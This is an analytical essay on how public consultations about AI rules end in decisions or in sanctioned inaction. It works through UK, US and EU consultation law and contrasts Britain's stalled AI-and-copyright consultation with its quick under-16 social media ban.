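# When public consultations on AI rules lead to decisions and when they justify inaction

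## What is a public consultation, and what counts as a decision?

In a public consultation, a public body formally invites comments on a question or proposal before deciding. A ministry or regulator publishes a document, sets a closing date, collects written answers and usually publishes some account of them. Governments in Britain, the United States, the European Union and elsewhere have consulted on rules for artificial intelligence, such as whether developers may train models on copyrighted works, what online services must do to protect children, and what duties the makers of the most capable models should have. Some of these consultations ended in a rule or an explained refusal to make one. Others left the question open, and ministers cited the consultation itself as a reason to leave it open.

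In *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014), Lord Wilson of the UK Supreme Court gave three purposes for public consultation. It should improve the decision, because officials receive relevant information and have it tested. It makes the people affected less likely to feel an injustice. It also reflects a democratic principle, which matters most when a measure will apply to everyone in an area. A government can serve all three purposes and still do what it first intended.

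### British policy consultations

English law imposes no general duty to consult. The Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Eveleigh and others* (2023) lists three situations in which the duty arises: a statute imposes it, the public body has created an expectation of consultation by promise or consistent past practice, or a failure to consult would be conspicuously unfair.

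The standards for doing it properly come from a 1985 dispute over school closures in the London borough of Brent, *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning*. Most parents received a thin consultation document on 4 or 5 June and had until 15 June to reply. The applicants' barrister, Stephen Sedley, proposed four requirements, now known as the Gunning principles, and the Supreme Court endorsed them in *Moseley*:

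1. The body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
2. It must give enough reasons for a proposal to let people consider it and respond intelligently.
3. It must allow adequate time for that consideration and response.
4. It must conscientiously take the responses into account when it settles the final measure.

A consultation can be "formative" even if ministers open it with a preferred option. In the High Court's *NAHT v Ofsted* (2025), a school leaders' union argued that England's schools inspectorate had settled on a five-point grading scale before consulting anyone. The inspectorate had set out five options, explained why it preferred one and invited other ideas. The judge refused to let the claim proceed. He held that a decision-maker may be predisposed towards a proposal as long as it remains open to changes, and that a court will intervene only where a process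 was so unfair as to be unlawful. The union then lost its appeal, according to Schools Week's *NAHT loses appeal against Ofsted judicial review refusal*.

A consultation can also happen too early for the Gunning principles to apply. *Eveleigh* concerned a UK Disability Survey that the government ran before it published a National Disability Strategy. Disabled claimants complained that the survey told them too little about the strategy for them to answer meaningfully. The Court of Appeal replied that the government did not yet have anything to tell them. The principles apply only where a public body proposes a specific decision that is likely to affect a person or a defined group directly, and where the proposal is developed enough for officials to explain it. The government had repeatedly called the survey a consultation, but the judges treated that as legally irrelevant.

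A second Court of Appeal ruling, in a 2025 case that the campaign group Liberty brought over protest regulations, further narrowed what counts as a formal consultation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm that acted for an organisation supporting Liberty, explains in *Another twist in the consultation case law* that even a crystallised proposal does not turn every exchange of views into a formal consultation, because judges look at the purpose and character of the whole exercise. So the vaguer a British government's question, the less the courts will require of it once people have responded. This matters for AI because departments often ask for views before they have a draft.

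Guidance fills some of the gap. The Cabinet Office's *Consultation principles* (2012), last revised in 2018, include a commitment to consult only on issues that are "genuinely undecided". Under its *2016 consultation principles* (2016), a department should publish its response within 12 weeks or explain why it cannot. The principles have no legal force, and ministers told Parliament that each department is accountable for its own practice (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Cabinet Office*).

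### Notice and comment, and requests for information

American agencies follow a tighter procedure called notice and comment, set out in section 553 of the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*. An agency first publishes a notice in the government's official journal. The notice must identify the agency's legal authority and give either the terms of the proposed rule or a description of the subjects and issues involved. Anyone interested may then submit data, views or arguments, which the agency must consider before it adopts the final rule. It must attach a concise statement of the rule's basis and purpose, and must normally publish the rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. Comment periods usually last 30 to 60 days but can reach 180 days or more for complex rules, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013).

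Section 553 does not expressly require agencies to answer comments, but judges have imposed that duty. As Levin recounts in an essay for the Yale Law Journal Forum, courts for decades considered an agency's replies when deciding whether a rule was arbitrary. About a decade ago, in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association*, the Supreme Court described a free-standing procedural duty to consider and respond to significant comments.

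These duties apply when an agency adopts a rule. Section 553 sets no deadline for finishing, and the Office of the Federal Register notes that an agency may terminate a rulemaking if the comments contain persuasive new data or raise difficult questions. Agencies can also skip the procedure for policy statements, for military and foreign affairs, and when they find "good cause" to do so. A court may later disagree, but according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026), skipping the procedure may already have had practical effects by then, such as longer compliance deadlines for a favoured industry.

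A request for information commits an agency to even less, since it contains no draft rule and creates no duty to make one. The agency can collect the replies, write a report, and take no further action. An advance notice of proposed rulemaking falls in between, because the agency uses it to get help shaping a rule it is already considering. The British counterpart to a request for information is the call for evidence. In another *Question to the Cabinet Office* on Parallel Parliament, ministers distinguish it from consultation on the details of a policy.

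Anyone who counts American consultations on AI has to distinguish potential regulations from requests for information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) examines 40 federal dockets, the public files of such proceedings, and includes both kinds. It covers only dockets that led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. That suited a study of what evidence commenters supply, but the collection cannot show how often an agency asks for comments and then issues no response.

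### The European Commission's calls for views

The European Commission proposes EU laws, and the European Parliament and the Council of member governments enact them. The EU treaties require the Commission to consult widely before it proposes a law, and its 2021 Better Regulation guidelines set out two main ways to do so. In a call for evidence, officials publish a short description of a problem and their options for addressing it, and people normally have four weeks to comment. A public consultation adds a questionnaire and normally runs for twelve weeks. Officials then summarise the replies.

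The European Commission does not have to propose anything after a consultation. If it does, Parliament and the Council may change the proposal a great deal or fail to adopt it, so a consultation can lead to a clear answer from the Commission without producing a law.

### Hearing people without obeying them

The public body does not have to follow the majority of replies in any of these forms. The US Office of the Federal Register states that an agency cannot base its final rule on the number of comments for and against. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission advises commenters that one well-supported comment often has more influence than a thousand form letters. Hywel Dda University Health Board, a Welsh health authority, states in *The nature of public consultation* that British consultations are not referendums in which the greatest number automatically wins.

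In *Moseley*, for example, Haringey council proposed to cut the relief on local tax that poorer residents received, because it was short of central government money. It wrote to 36,000 households and received 1,287 replies. On the central question, whether to spread the cut equally among recipients of working age, 43% of those who completed the questionnaire agreed and 44% disagreed. The council went ahead but exempted disabled people, partly because of respondents' comments. The Supreme Court declared the consultation unlawful because the council had presented the cut as inevitable and had never mentioned that it could instead raise the tax, reduce services or draw on reserves. The close split played no part in the ruling. The court did not order a fresh consultation, since the scheme had by then been running for well over a year.

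A duty to respond to comments does not require an agency to change anything. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that roughly two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love attributes this to agencies acknowledging comments to build a record they can defend in court.

*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), by Sherry Arnstein, an American writer on urban planning, describes eight rungs ordered by how much power citizens hold. She classed the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, as nonparticipation, and the next three, informing, consultation and placation, as tokenism. The top three are partnership, delegated power and citizen control. Consultation is on the fourth rung because people can speak but have no assurance that anyone will act on what they say. The fourth Gunning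 principle partly addresses her complaint by requiring officials to consider responses conscientiously, but it doesn't give citizens any more power over the decision.

The International Association for Public Participation (IAP2), a body of practitioners, later produced a gentler scale with five levels: inform, consult, involve, collaborate and empower. Arnstein's scale treats more citizen power as better, whereas IAP2's lets organisers choose the level that suits their purpose, then holds them to the promise to the public attached to that level. At the "consult" level, they promise only to listen and to report back on how the public's input influenced the decision. A government can therefore reject most of what it hears and still keep its promise if it explains why, but it breaks that promise if it never reports back. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) applied the IAP2 scale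 to AI consultations in Australia, Colombia and the United States and concluded that officials in all three had failed to create such a feedback loop.

### Five outcomes

If a consultation need not end in the answer most respondents wanted, it makes sense to judge its result by whether somebody made a choice. There are five possible outcomes.

| Outcome | What the public body does | Is it a decision? |
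|---|---|---|
| Rule adopted | Makes a specific rule, or commits itself to one that a legislature must still enact | Yes |
| Reasoned refusal | Decides explicitly not to act, and gives reasons | Yes |
| Dated deferral | Postpones, and names the missing evidence, who will gather it and when the matter returns | Not yet, but the public can hold the body to the date |
| Open-ended deferral | Postpones without a date, an owner or a test for acting, often in the language of monitoring or exploring | No |
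| Silence or abandonment | Publishes no answer, or drops the question without a reasoned choice | No |

Open-ended deferral and silence or abandonment become *sanctioned inaction* when the public body cites the consultation as its reason. Silence qualifies, for example, if a department answers every enquiry for two years by saying it is still analysing responses. An equally long delay that the department blames on an election or a lawsuit does not qualify.

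A refusal is hard to distinguish from an open-ended deferral because both leave in place the default, the legal position that continues if nobody decides. If a minister says that the government will not legislate because respondents could not agree, that is a reasoned refusal. The reason may be poor, but someone has taken responsibility for the default and critics have an argument to attack. If the minister instead cites the same disagreement and says that the government will keep exploring the options, that is a deferral, since nobody has chosen whether to keep the default.

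A single consultation often contains several questions with different outcomes, so each question has to be classified separately. Suppose a ministry asks the public whether AI-generated images should carry a label, whether schools should be free to use software that infers pupils' emotions from their faces, and whether developers should publish lists of their training data. Six months after receiving 4,000 replies, it issues a regulation that makes labels compulsory. It announces that it will not write a new rule on emotion software, citing the provision of privacy law that already forbids the practice in schools. It reports that respondents held "strongly opposed views" on training data and that it will "continue to monitor developments".

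The labelling question ended in an adopted rule, the schools question in a reasoned refusal, and the training-data question in an open-ended deferral. The deferral is sanctioned inaction because the ministry gave the division among respondents as its reason. A headline saying the ministry had "acted on AI" would be true but would leave out the third result. The postponement would have been a dated deferral if the ministry had asked its statistics office to measure, by June, the cost of publishing such lists, and had promised a decision in September. If the ministry then announced nothing in September, the entry would change to silence.

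A decision still counts if it is later overturned. If a court annuls a labelling rule eight months after a ministry adopts it, the record should show both the adoption and the annulment. Otherwise the annulled rule would look like one that was never adopted, and the two outcomes have different causes. The record should also distinguish an announced rule from one in force, since months or years can pass between a minister's commitment and the law taking effect.

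### Why inaction counts as a result

The idea that not deciding can be an exercise of power goes back to the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), they criticized colleagues who studied power by watching who won open disputes. They argued that power has a second face, in which people uphold values and procedures that confine politics to safe questions and so keep awkward issues from becoming disputes. They gave the example of a professor who resolves to attack a long-standing policy at a faculty meeting but then stays silent, perhaps because he fears seeming disloyal or expects no support. A record of the meeting's votes would not show that he had wanted to challenge the policy.

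Critics replied that a researcher cannot observe an event that did not happen, and that almost anything a government leaves undone could count as a non-decision. The objection is strong in general but much weaker for consultations, because a ministry that consults has put its question in writing, with a date, and anyone can check later whether an answer came. However, consultations show only a late form of non-decision, because the issues Bachrach and Baratz cared most about never reach the agenda and so never appear in a consultation paper.

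Their theory also tends to attribute inaction to powerful people who want the issue suppressed. Allan McConnell and Paul 't Hart, in *Inaction and Public Policy* (2019), distinguished five kinds of inaction by their source. Policymakers may calculate that holding back, at least for now, serves them or the public better. They may believe on ideological grounds that government should stay out. Other actors, such as coalition partners, may impose inaction on them. They may want to act but lack the means. Or they may fail to act because nobody noticed the problem. A ministry that has just consulted on a problem can hardly claim not to have noticed it, but any of the other four could explain a promise to keep monitoring. "Sanctioned inaction" therefore describes only what a government published, not its motives, which outsiders seldom see.

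### Six conditions to compare

Six features of a consultation might affect how it ends. The available cases on AI are few, and none is an experiment. The features also tend to occur together. For example, a legislature that gives a regulator power to make a rule will often set a deadline in the same Act. Causation can also run in reverse, as when ministers publish a detailed draft because they have already made up their minds. Comparing cases can therefore show that decisions tended to come where a feature was present, but it cannot isolate that feature's effect.

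1. Whether the body already holds the power to act. A regulator with rule-making powers can finish the job itself, while a ministry that needs new legislation must find a bill, parliamentary time and votes.
2. Whether there is a deadline. A date in law, or in a public promise, turns delay into something that opponents can point to.
3. Whether there is a specific draft. Respondents can accept, amend or reject a text. When they answer an open question, officials still have to build a proposal afterwards. In Britain a specific proposal also helps to bring the Gunning principles into play.
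4. How directly interests conflict. If the parties differ over cost or timing, officials can look for a middle. If one side wants payment for exactly what the other wants free, there may be no middle to find.
5. Who gains from the default. A group that does well under the existing law needs only delay. Where the existing law is unclear, both sides may believe that it favours them, and then neither has much reason to give way.
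6. Whether one department owns the question. Where two ministries share it, and each answers to a different industry, either can hold up an answer and neither has to give one.

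## Why did Britain's consultation on AI and copyright end without a decision on training?

In December 2024 the British government asked whether AI developers should need permission to train models on copyrighted works, and stated its preferred answer. Fifteen months later it dropped that preference without choosing another or setting a date for a decision. In its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government explained that respondents held strong and conflicting views, that the evidence had gaps, and that technology, markets and foreign law were still changing. The consultation therefore ended in officially approved inaction on training, although the government rejected several other measures and proposed one change to the law in the same report.

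### The law while nobody decides

To train large AI models, developers normally have to copy billions of texts, images or recordings. Narayan, a technology minister, told Parliament that copying protected material in the UK infringes copyright unless a licence or an exception applies (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research, and the exception for temporary copies has narrow conditions. A company that trains a commercial model in Britain on unlicensed books will therefore usually infringe copyright.

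Copyright is territorial, so the law of the country where the copying happens applies. Suppose a company in Oregon copies a British novelist's books from the web, trains a model there and sells access to it to customers in Leeds. The company will argue that the copying is fair use, an American defence that courts assess case by case. The novelist can sue in England if the model reproduces a substantial part of a book for one of those customers. If it doesn't, the main remaining option in England is a claim for secondary infringement, which covers importing an article that the importer knows, or has reason to believe, is an infringing copy.

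The High Court ruled on such a claim in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, which a picture library brought against the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion. As the UK government summarises the judgment, a model can count as an "article" even though it is intangible. But the judge found that Stable Diffusion contained no copies of Getty's pictures, so it was not an infringing copy. She also held that a model is imported only if users in Britain can download it, which excludes models that run on foreign servers. The ruling was under appeal when the government reported. A Munich court had meanwhile found, in *GEMA v OpenAI*, that a language model did retain song lyrics from its training, so whether a model contains copies may vary from one model to another.

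The default therefore restricts those who copy in Britain the most. Many UK start-ups take a foreign model and train it further on specialist data, and they may struggle to move that work abroad. The biggest developers already train elsewhere. The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an economic impact assessment published with the report, says officials knew of no training of frontier models, the most capable kind, in UK data centres. British authors and musicians thus have a strong right that they can seldom use against the companies they most want to reach. Those companies can sell to British customers without any change in British law. Both sides complain about this, but either could lose from reform.

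### Two failures before 2024

Ministers had already tried to change the rule once. The Intellectual Property Office, which handles copyright policy, consulted on a change in the winter of 2021–22. In June 2022 the government announced a copyright exception that would let anyone mine works for any purpose, with no opt-out. Publishers, musicians and other right holders objected fiercely. In February 2023 George Freeman, a science minister, told MPs that the government would not go ahead.

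The first consultation therefore produced a decision, which the government then reversed. The Intellectual Property Office next brought AI companies and rights holders together to write a voluntary code of practice, but in February 2024 the government conceded that the two sides could not agree on one.

A Labour government took office that July. By the time it opened its own consultation, those involved knew that right holders could block a broad copyright exception and that the two industries would not reach an agreement on their own.

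### Four options and 11,520 responses

The new consultation ran for ten weeks, from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. Ministers set three objectives: right holders should control the use of their work and be able to charge for it, developers should have lawful access to large amounts of material, and everyone should know more about what goes into a model. They offered four options:

- Option 0: leave the law as it is.
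- Option 1: strengthen copyright, so that developers need a licence in all cases.
- Option 2: create a broad data mining exception, with no opt-out.
- Option 3: create a data mining exception from which right holders can opt out, with rules on transparency.

The government preferred option 3, which resembled existing EU law. Britain still has option 0, which leaves the law unchanged, even though the government's initial assessment was that this option met none of the three objectives.

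The UK government received 11,520 responses. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), its progress statement to Parliament, reports that 88% of the roughly 10,100 respondents to the online survey chose option 1, 7% option 0, 3% option 3 (the government's preferred option) and 0.5% option 2, while 1.5% stated no preference. For the final report, officials also tried to record the preferences of about 1,400 people who had replied by email. Including them lowered support for option 1 to 81%, raised support for option 0 to 10% and left option 3 at 3%.

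These figures show that very few respondents supported ministers' preferred option. They do not measure public opinion, because respondents chose to take part and most spoke for the creative industries. More than 3,000 replies were copied or adapted from campaigners' templates.

Support for option 1 was also less radical than the option's label suggests. Many of its supporters were content with existing copyright law and wanted help enforcing it. They mainly wanted developers to disclose what they had trained on, because a photographer cannot sue over a picture, or charge for it, without knowing that someone used it. Most supporters of options 0 and 1 held similar views on the substance of copyright law.

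### Why option 3 had critics on both sides

Most technology respondents wanted some kind of exception. According to the UK government's summary, the IP Federation, which represents innovative companies, urged ministers to enact option 3 without delay. Google supported a modified version of option 3 and a separate exception for research. The trade association techUK said some of its members considered option 3 the minimum Britain needed to stay competitive.

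Others in the sector preferred option 2. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, argued that a straightforward exception would give companies the legal certainty they need before investing billions of pounds. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also backed option 2, as did the Startup Coalition, a group for young British technology companies. Several developers of large models thought an opt-out could be made easy to use, but expected that so many right holders would then opt out that the exception would cover too little material to be worth having.

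Right holders predicted the opposite, that opting out would be so laborious that few small creators would manage it. The Creators' Rights Alliance, an umbrella group, called the task "impossible" for people with large numbers of works. Sony Music Entertainment argued that without a working opt-out, option 3 would amount to option 2. Many also objected on principle, because copyright normally requires users to get permission first.

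The two predictions could not both come true for the same works. Option 3 would have left developers roughly where option 0 leaves them if nearly all rights holders had opted out, and it would have worked like option 2 if hardly any had. Ministers could not forecast how many would opt out, and each side assumed the number that would hurt it.

Better technology might have narrowed the range, but the parties also disagreed about what an opt-out should do. Developers favoured signals attached to a web location, such as robots.txt, a file in which a website owner states which pages automated programs may collect. This works for a newspaper with its own site but does little for an illustrator whose drawing has been reposted on a social network, where the platform may also remove the data naming the drawing's owner. Right holders therefore wanted the opt-out attached to the work itself, so that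 it covered every copy. OpenAI replied that if people could opt out at any time, developers would have to check and clean their data before every new training run.

### Parliament required a report but no choice

While the consultation was open, the Data (Use and Access) Bill was going through Parliament. It dealt mainly with other uses of data, but peers led by Beeban Kidron, a film director with no party affiliation, used it to press for action on AI. The Lords voted several times to make AI companies disclose the copyrighted works they use, and the government used its Commons majority to remove the provisions. Other failed amendments would have extended British copyright rules to models trained overseas, or made the data protection regulator responsible for AI and copyright.

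Opponents of the government's approach got three reporting duties instead. Section 135 of the resulting Act required an economic impact assessment of all four options. Section 136 gave the Secretary of State nine months to publish a report on the use of copyright works in developing AI systems. The Secretary of State had to consider the four options, take the consultation responses into account, and "make proposals" on technical standards, access to data, disclosure by developers, licensing and enforcement. The proposals also had to cover systems developed abroad. Section 137 required a progress statement in the meantime.

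Section 136 did not require the minister to pick an option, and it did not define "proposal", so proposing to keep monitoring a market arguably counted. In the final report, ministers repeatedly met the duty to make proposals this way, with sentences beginning "We propose to continue monitoring".

The government issued the progress statement in December 2025 and the report and impact assessment on 18 March 2026, as the nine-month deadline arrived. By then the consultation had been closed for more than a year, although the Cabinet Office's principles call for the government to respond within 12 weeks or explain why not. Much of the further discussion also came late. Ministers first brought the two industries together in July 2025, and the four expert working groups, on standards, transparency, licensing and support for creators, did not meet until late November and early December.

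### What the government decided

The consultation covered many topics besides training, and the UK government dealt with each one separately. The table classifies each topic using the five outcomes defined earlier.

| Topic | Proposal of March 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Exception with opt-out, or a narrower one for uses such as research | No preferred option; gather more evidence | Open-ended deferral |
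| Broad exception without opt-out | Not taken forward "at this time" | Reasoned refusal |
| Copyright rules for models trained abroad | No change "at this time"; leave the law to the courts | Reasoned refusal |
| Disclosure of training data | Develop best practice; "continue monitoring" foreign rules | Open-ended deferral |
| Labels on AI output, and technical standards | Encourage good practice; keep watching other countries | Open-ended deferral |
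| Licensing | No intervention "at this stage" | Reasoned refusal |
| A regulator for AI and copyright | No new body, and no new duties for existing ones | Reasoned refusal |
| Works made wholly by computer | Remove their copyright protection | Change proposed, needing legislation |
| Digital replicas of a person's face or voice | Explore options, with a consultation due in summer 2026 | Dated deferral |

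The four refusals are hedged with phrases such as "at this time", which leave ministers free to return to the subject, so a stricter reader might count some of them as deferrals. They are listed as refusals because the government said plainly what it would not do and why. For example, it argued that forcing developers of foreign-trained models to comply with British copyright law might lead some to withdraw their products from Britain, which would harm everyone who uses them.

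It is harder to say whether ministers made a decision on the opt-out exception. They withdrew their preference for it, which was a real concession to the creative industries, but they did not rule it out. They also did not adopt option 0, which would have left the law as it was. Announcing that choice on the grounds that no reform had proved its worth would have been a reasoned refusal. Instead, they wrote that the existing law would continue in the absence of new legislation while they gathered evidence.

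The consultation produced a clearer answer on computer-generated works. Since 1988, British law has given 50 years' protection to works that a computer generates without a human author. Few other countries do this. The provision is also hard to reconcile with the requirement that a protected work be original, because judges now define originality by an author's personal creative choices. Fewer than half of respondents addressed the subject, but 78% of those who did so online opposed keeping the protection. Some AI companies expected its removal not to affect them. OpenAI pointed out that it claims no copyright in its models' output.

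Ministers reached a decision on copyright protection for computer-generated works partly because the stakes were low and partly because of how they had framed the question. In the consultation paper, they said they would remove the protection unless respondents supplied enough evidence of its benefits. Hardly anyone did, so the lack of evidence led to a decision to remove it. On training, ministers said they would not introduce option 3, an exception with an opt-out for rights holders, until they were confident that it would meet their objectives, so a lack of evidence favoured the existing law. The government had poor evidence on both questions but reached a conclusion on only one, which suggests that the delay on training depended on which side had to supply the proof as well as on weak evidence.

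### How well the reasons stand up

Ministers' first reason was that the parties had reached no consensus. This was true, but it was already true when the consultation began, since the attempt at a voluntary code had collapsed ten months earlier. Ministers also decided other questions despite disagreement, rejecting both option 2, which many large AI developers wanted, and a regulator, which many creative organisations wanted.

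Britain also put off a decision on transparency, despite broad agreement. More than 90% of respondents thought developers should disclose the sources of their training material, and technology companies accepted the principle. Publishers and developers disagreed about how much detail to require. Publishers wanted information about individual works, while developers offered general summaries and warned that a small company could not identify every right holder in billions of items. A rule could require something between a full list and a voluntary summary, and the EU and California had each adopted one. Lack of consensus therefore explains the deadlock over payment better than it explains the deferral on transparency.

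The UK government's impact assessment better supports the second reason, weak evidence. Officials put no monetary value on the costs and benefits of any option and declined to name a preferred one. The available surveys were often poor, and many came from interested parties. In one survey of creators, reported by a musicians' society, 99% said AI companies had scraped their work without consent. In another, from an organisation that collects royalties for artists, 22% had identified such a use and 63% were unsure. Evidence from the other side included research commissioned by Microsoft and surveys from a technology trade association whose members largely want an exception.

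The assessment also gave ministers little reason to expect much from option 3. Officials thought copyright was probably one barrier to training advanced models in Britain, and noted that UK companies' share of the world's notable models had fallen from about 11% in 2010–14 to zero in 2025. But they listed the supply of computing power and the price of energy as other possible causes. Only about 1% of businesses told the Office for National Statistics that legal risk over copyright was preventing or delaying their use of AI.

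Officials had to weigh that uncertain gain against the creative industries, which were worth £146 billion to the economy in 2024, although that total includes £62 billion from software and computer services. Option 1 carried a different risk, that foreign developers would withdraw their models and Britain could lose part of the productivity gain that officials, using OECD estimates, valued at £55–140 billion in 2030. Meta, the owner of Facebook, had already held back a version of its Llama model from the EU in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation. But officials acknowledged that the EU's transparency rules had not driven the leading models away.

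A minister reading this could reasonably conclude that each reform might do visible harm and that nobody could estimate the benefit. By leaving the law alone, ministers avoided responsibility for either harm. This is an inference from the documents, which do not record what ministers said to each other, but it explains the outcome better than a shortage of data does.

The third reason was foreign litigation. In the impact assessment, officials considered two futures. In the first, the United States and other countries continue to let developers train on public material without a licence. A British exception would then change little, because large developers can already use those works abroad. In the second, licensing spreads because foreign courts side with right holders, or because tools for blocking automated collection improve. An exception would then make Britain unusually permissive,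 so it would attract more developers and cost right holders more. The value of the reform therefore depends on what happens abroad, and ministers could learn something by waiting.

The government did not say how much it needed to learn. More than 70 copyright cases against AI companies had reportedly begun in American courts, with no common end date. The Getty appeal may clarify when a model counts as an infringing copy, but the courts will not decide whether Parliament should create an exception. The government named several sources of new evidence, including commissioned research on creative businesses and a regular study of the AI sector. It therefore met two of the three conditions for a dated deferral, because it identified what was missing and who would look for it. In its conclusions on training, it did not meet the third condition, which is to set a time for returning to the question.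 It also did not specify any finding that would favour one option over another.

The government's wording had also changed little as the work went on. Asked whether it would regulate AI companies' use of protected material, Murray (2026) said in a written answer in January, before the report appeared, that the priority was to get this right and not to legislate prematurely. In March ministers wrote that they must take the time needed to get this right.

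### After the report

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026) twelve days before the government reported. According to the Society for Computers and Law's summary, *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report*, the committee wanted a final decision within a year and, until then, a clear statement that ministers would not introduce an exception with an opt-out. The government then provided neither. The committee argued that mixed messages and the long consultation had undermined trust and stalled licensing and investment.

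The government, by contrast, described licensing as growing, and cited research that counted 14 deals in 2024 involving publishers with British parent companies. Both claims can be true, because companies may sign more licences each year and still sign fewer than they would under settled law, but nobody has measured the difference. Most of the publicly known deals involve large news and academic publishers, so growth there is weak evidence of growth for freelance illustrators or small record labels.

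The UK government's *Government response to the Committee's report 'AI, copyright and the creative industries'* (2026) was published on 15 May. Much of it repeated the March position that ministers had no preferred option and would not intervene on licensing or transparency for now, according to the law firm Wiggin's *ai copyright and the creative industries government responds to committee report*. The committee's chair, Baroness Keeley, nevertheless welcomed the confirmation that ministers no longer favoured the opt-out exception (option 3), in a statement carried by Wired-Gov's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026). For right holders who had feared that exception, a deferral was much better than the decision ministers had originally planned.

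SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* lists four smaller pieces of work that the government did commit to: a consultation on digital replicas in the summer, a taskforce on labelling, a review of the ways creators can control their work online, and a working group on small and independent creative organisations. The government then referred later demands to this work. When more than 10,000 people signed a petition for a legal duty to disclose training data (Phelan, *Protect creators' rights*), the government answered on 27 August 2026 that it would look at best practice on disclosure as part of the review of creator control.

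The consultation on digital replicas is the easiest of the four to check. Copyright protects a recording of a song but not the singer's voice, and people in Britain have no general right over their own image, so a performer imitated with AI may have no claim. The 2024–25 consultation included some initial questions on this. Respondents showed some support for stronger protection but did not agree on its form, and in March ministers promised to consult again by a set date. By mid-October 2026 that date had passed and the new consultation had not opened.

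Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons committee on digital, culture, media and sport, raised that delay and five other matters with the creative industries minister, Ian Murray, in a letter of 13 October (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). She asked when the consultation would start, what progress he had made in setting up the labelling taskforce, whether its interim report would still appear in the autumn, and when the review of creator control would be published.

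Dinenage first asked which minister was in charge of AI and copyright after a recent reorganisation of government departments. The science and culture departments had issued the consultation jointly with the Intellectual Property Office, and their two Secretaries of State had appeared together before a parliamentary committee to answer questions about it. The science department's task was to help the AI industry grow, while the culture department's was to look after the creative industries. Nineteen months after the consultation closed, Dinenage wrote that it was still unclear which of them led on the policy, and she asked for an answer by 30 October.

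## Why did Britain's consultation on children's online safety lead to an announced ban within three weeks?

On 2 March 2026, the British government opened a consultation on children's lives online, sixteen days before it reported that it had no preferred option on AI training. The consultation closed on 26 May, and 20 days later, on 15 June, ministers announced that they would ban social media companies from offering their services to anyone under 16. They had started arranging the legal power before they read any replies, had promised an answer by the summer, and could copy much of the rule from Australia. Other parts of the consultation moved more slowly, and ministers at first gave no answer to the demand that young people made most consistently at the government's own events.

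### Power first, questions second

On 16 February Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced new legal powers so that ministers could act on the consultation's results without waiting for a new Act of Parliament, according to *Growing up in the online world* (2026), the consultation's official page from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Liz Kendall, DSIT's Secretary of State, explained the method in a written statement on 2 March, published as UK Parliament's *Growing up in the online world* (2026). The government would amend the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill, already before Parliament, so that ministers could later make regulations restricting or banning children of certain ages. She said they would use the consultation's findings "without prejudging its outcomes".

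DSIT asked whether social media should have a minimum age and, if so, what age. It also asked about AI chatbots, age checks, mobile phones in schools, the age at which children can consent to companies using their data, and features that encourage long use, such as infinite scrolling.

By mid-June the bill had become law, and DSIT announced the ban in a progress statement laid before Parliament under the new Act. DSIT left the less urgent questions to a full response, which MLex's *AI chatbots face mandatory breaks for UK users under 18* (2026) dates to 15 July.

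A ministerial statement on 8 September dealt with a separate measure. In June ministers had given technology companies three months to show how they would stop children from taking, sharing or viewing nude images on phones and tablets. Lisa Nandy, whose Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) had taken over online safety, told MPs that Apple and Google had made useful commitments but that these did not match the scale of the problem (Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026)). She promised to introduce a separate Act requiring such protections "as soon as we can", but gave no date, and said the government would reconsider if the companies solved the problem first.

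The ban, by contrast, stayed on schedule through a change of prime minister and department. Ministers had promised to bring regulations to Parliament by the end of the year, and DCMS's *Childhood first* (2026) announced them for 8 December. The ban is due to start on 26 May 2027, exactly a year after the consultation closed. It covers services that let users see other people's content and have either an infinite feed or a set of "persuasive" features, such as visible likes and recommendation algorithms, alongside prominent ways to interact. The government expects it to cover YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat, X, Facebook, Reddit, Threads, Twitch, Discord and Pinterest. Ofcom, the communications regulator, will publish the list in May.

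A company can escape the ban by removing the features that the test depends on, as Self explains in *Under-16s to face social media ban from May 2027* (2026). Ministers may welcome that, since they say they are targeting harmful design. Anna Sabine, a Liberal Democrat spokesperson, called the ban "riddled with loopholes" and pointed out that children could still scroll without an account. DCMS has promised further regulations on that by May 2027.

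### Who replied, and what they wanted

Ministers said that more than 116,000 people had responded. The exact figure was 116,211, and the breakdown that DSIT published on 4 June shows that this total combined several kinds of response.

| Route | Responses | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Full questionnaire | 24,534 | Anyone who chose to |
| Shorter survey for parents and carers | 39,116 | Parents and carers who chose to |
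| Shorter survey for young people | 5,113 | People aged 10 to 21 who chose to |
| Panel of parents and carers | 5,011 | A sample recruited to match the population |
| Panel of young people | 9,017 | A sample aged 10 to 21, recruited to match the population |
| Campaign emails | 33,141 | People who sent identical or nearly identical text |
| Other emails | 279 | Often charities, companies and other organisations |

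More than a quarter of the responses were campaign emails. Another 12% came from the two panels recruited by the polling company Savanta, whose members would probably not otherwise have written to the government. Some people may have replied by more than one route, and DSIT did not remove any duplicates. The "14,000 children" whom ministers often mentioned include young adults up to 21, and nearly two-thirds of the 14,000 came from the panel.

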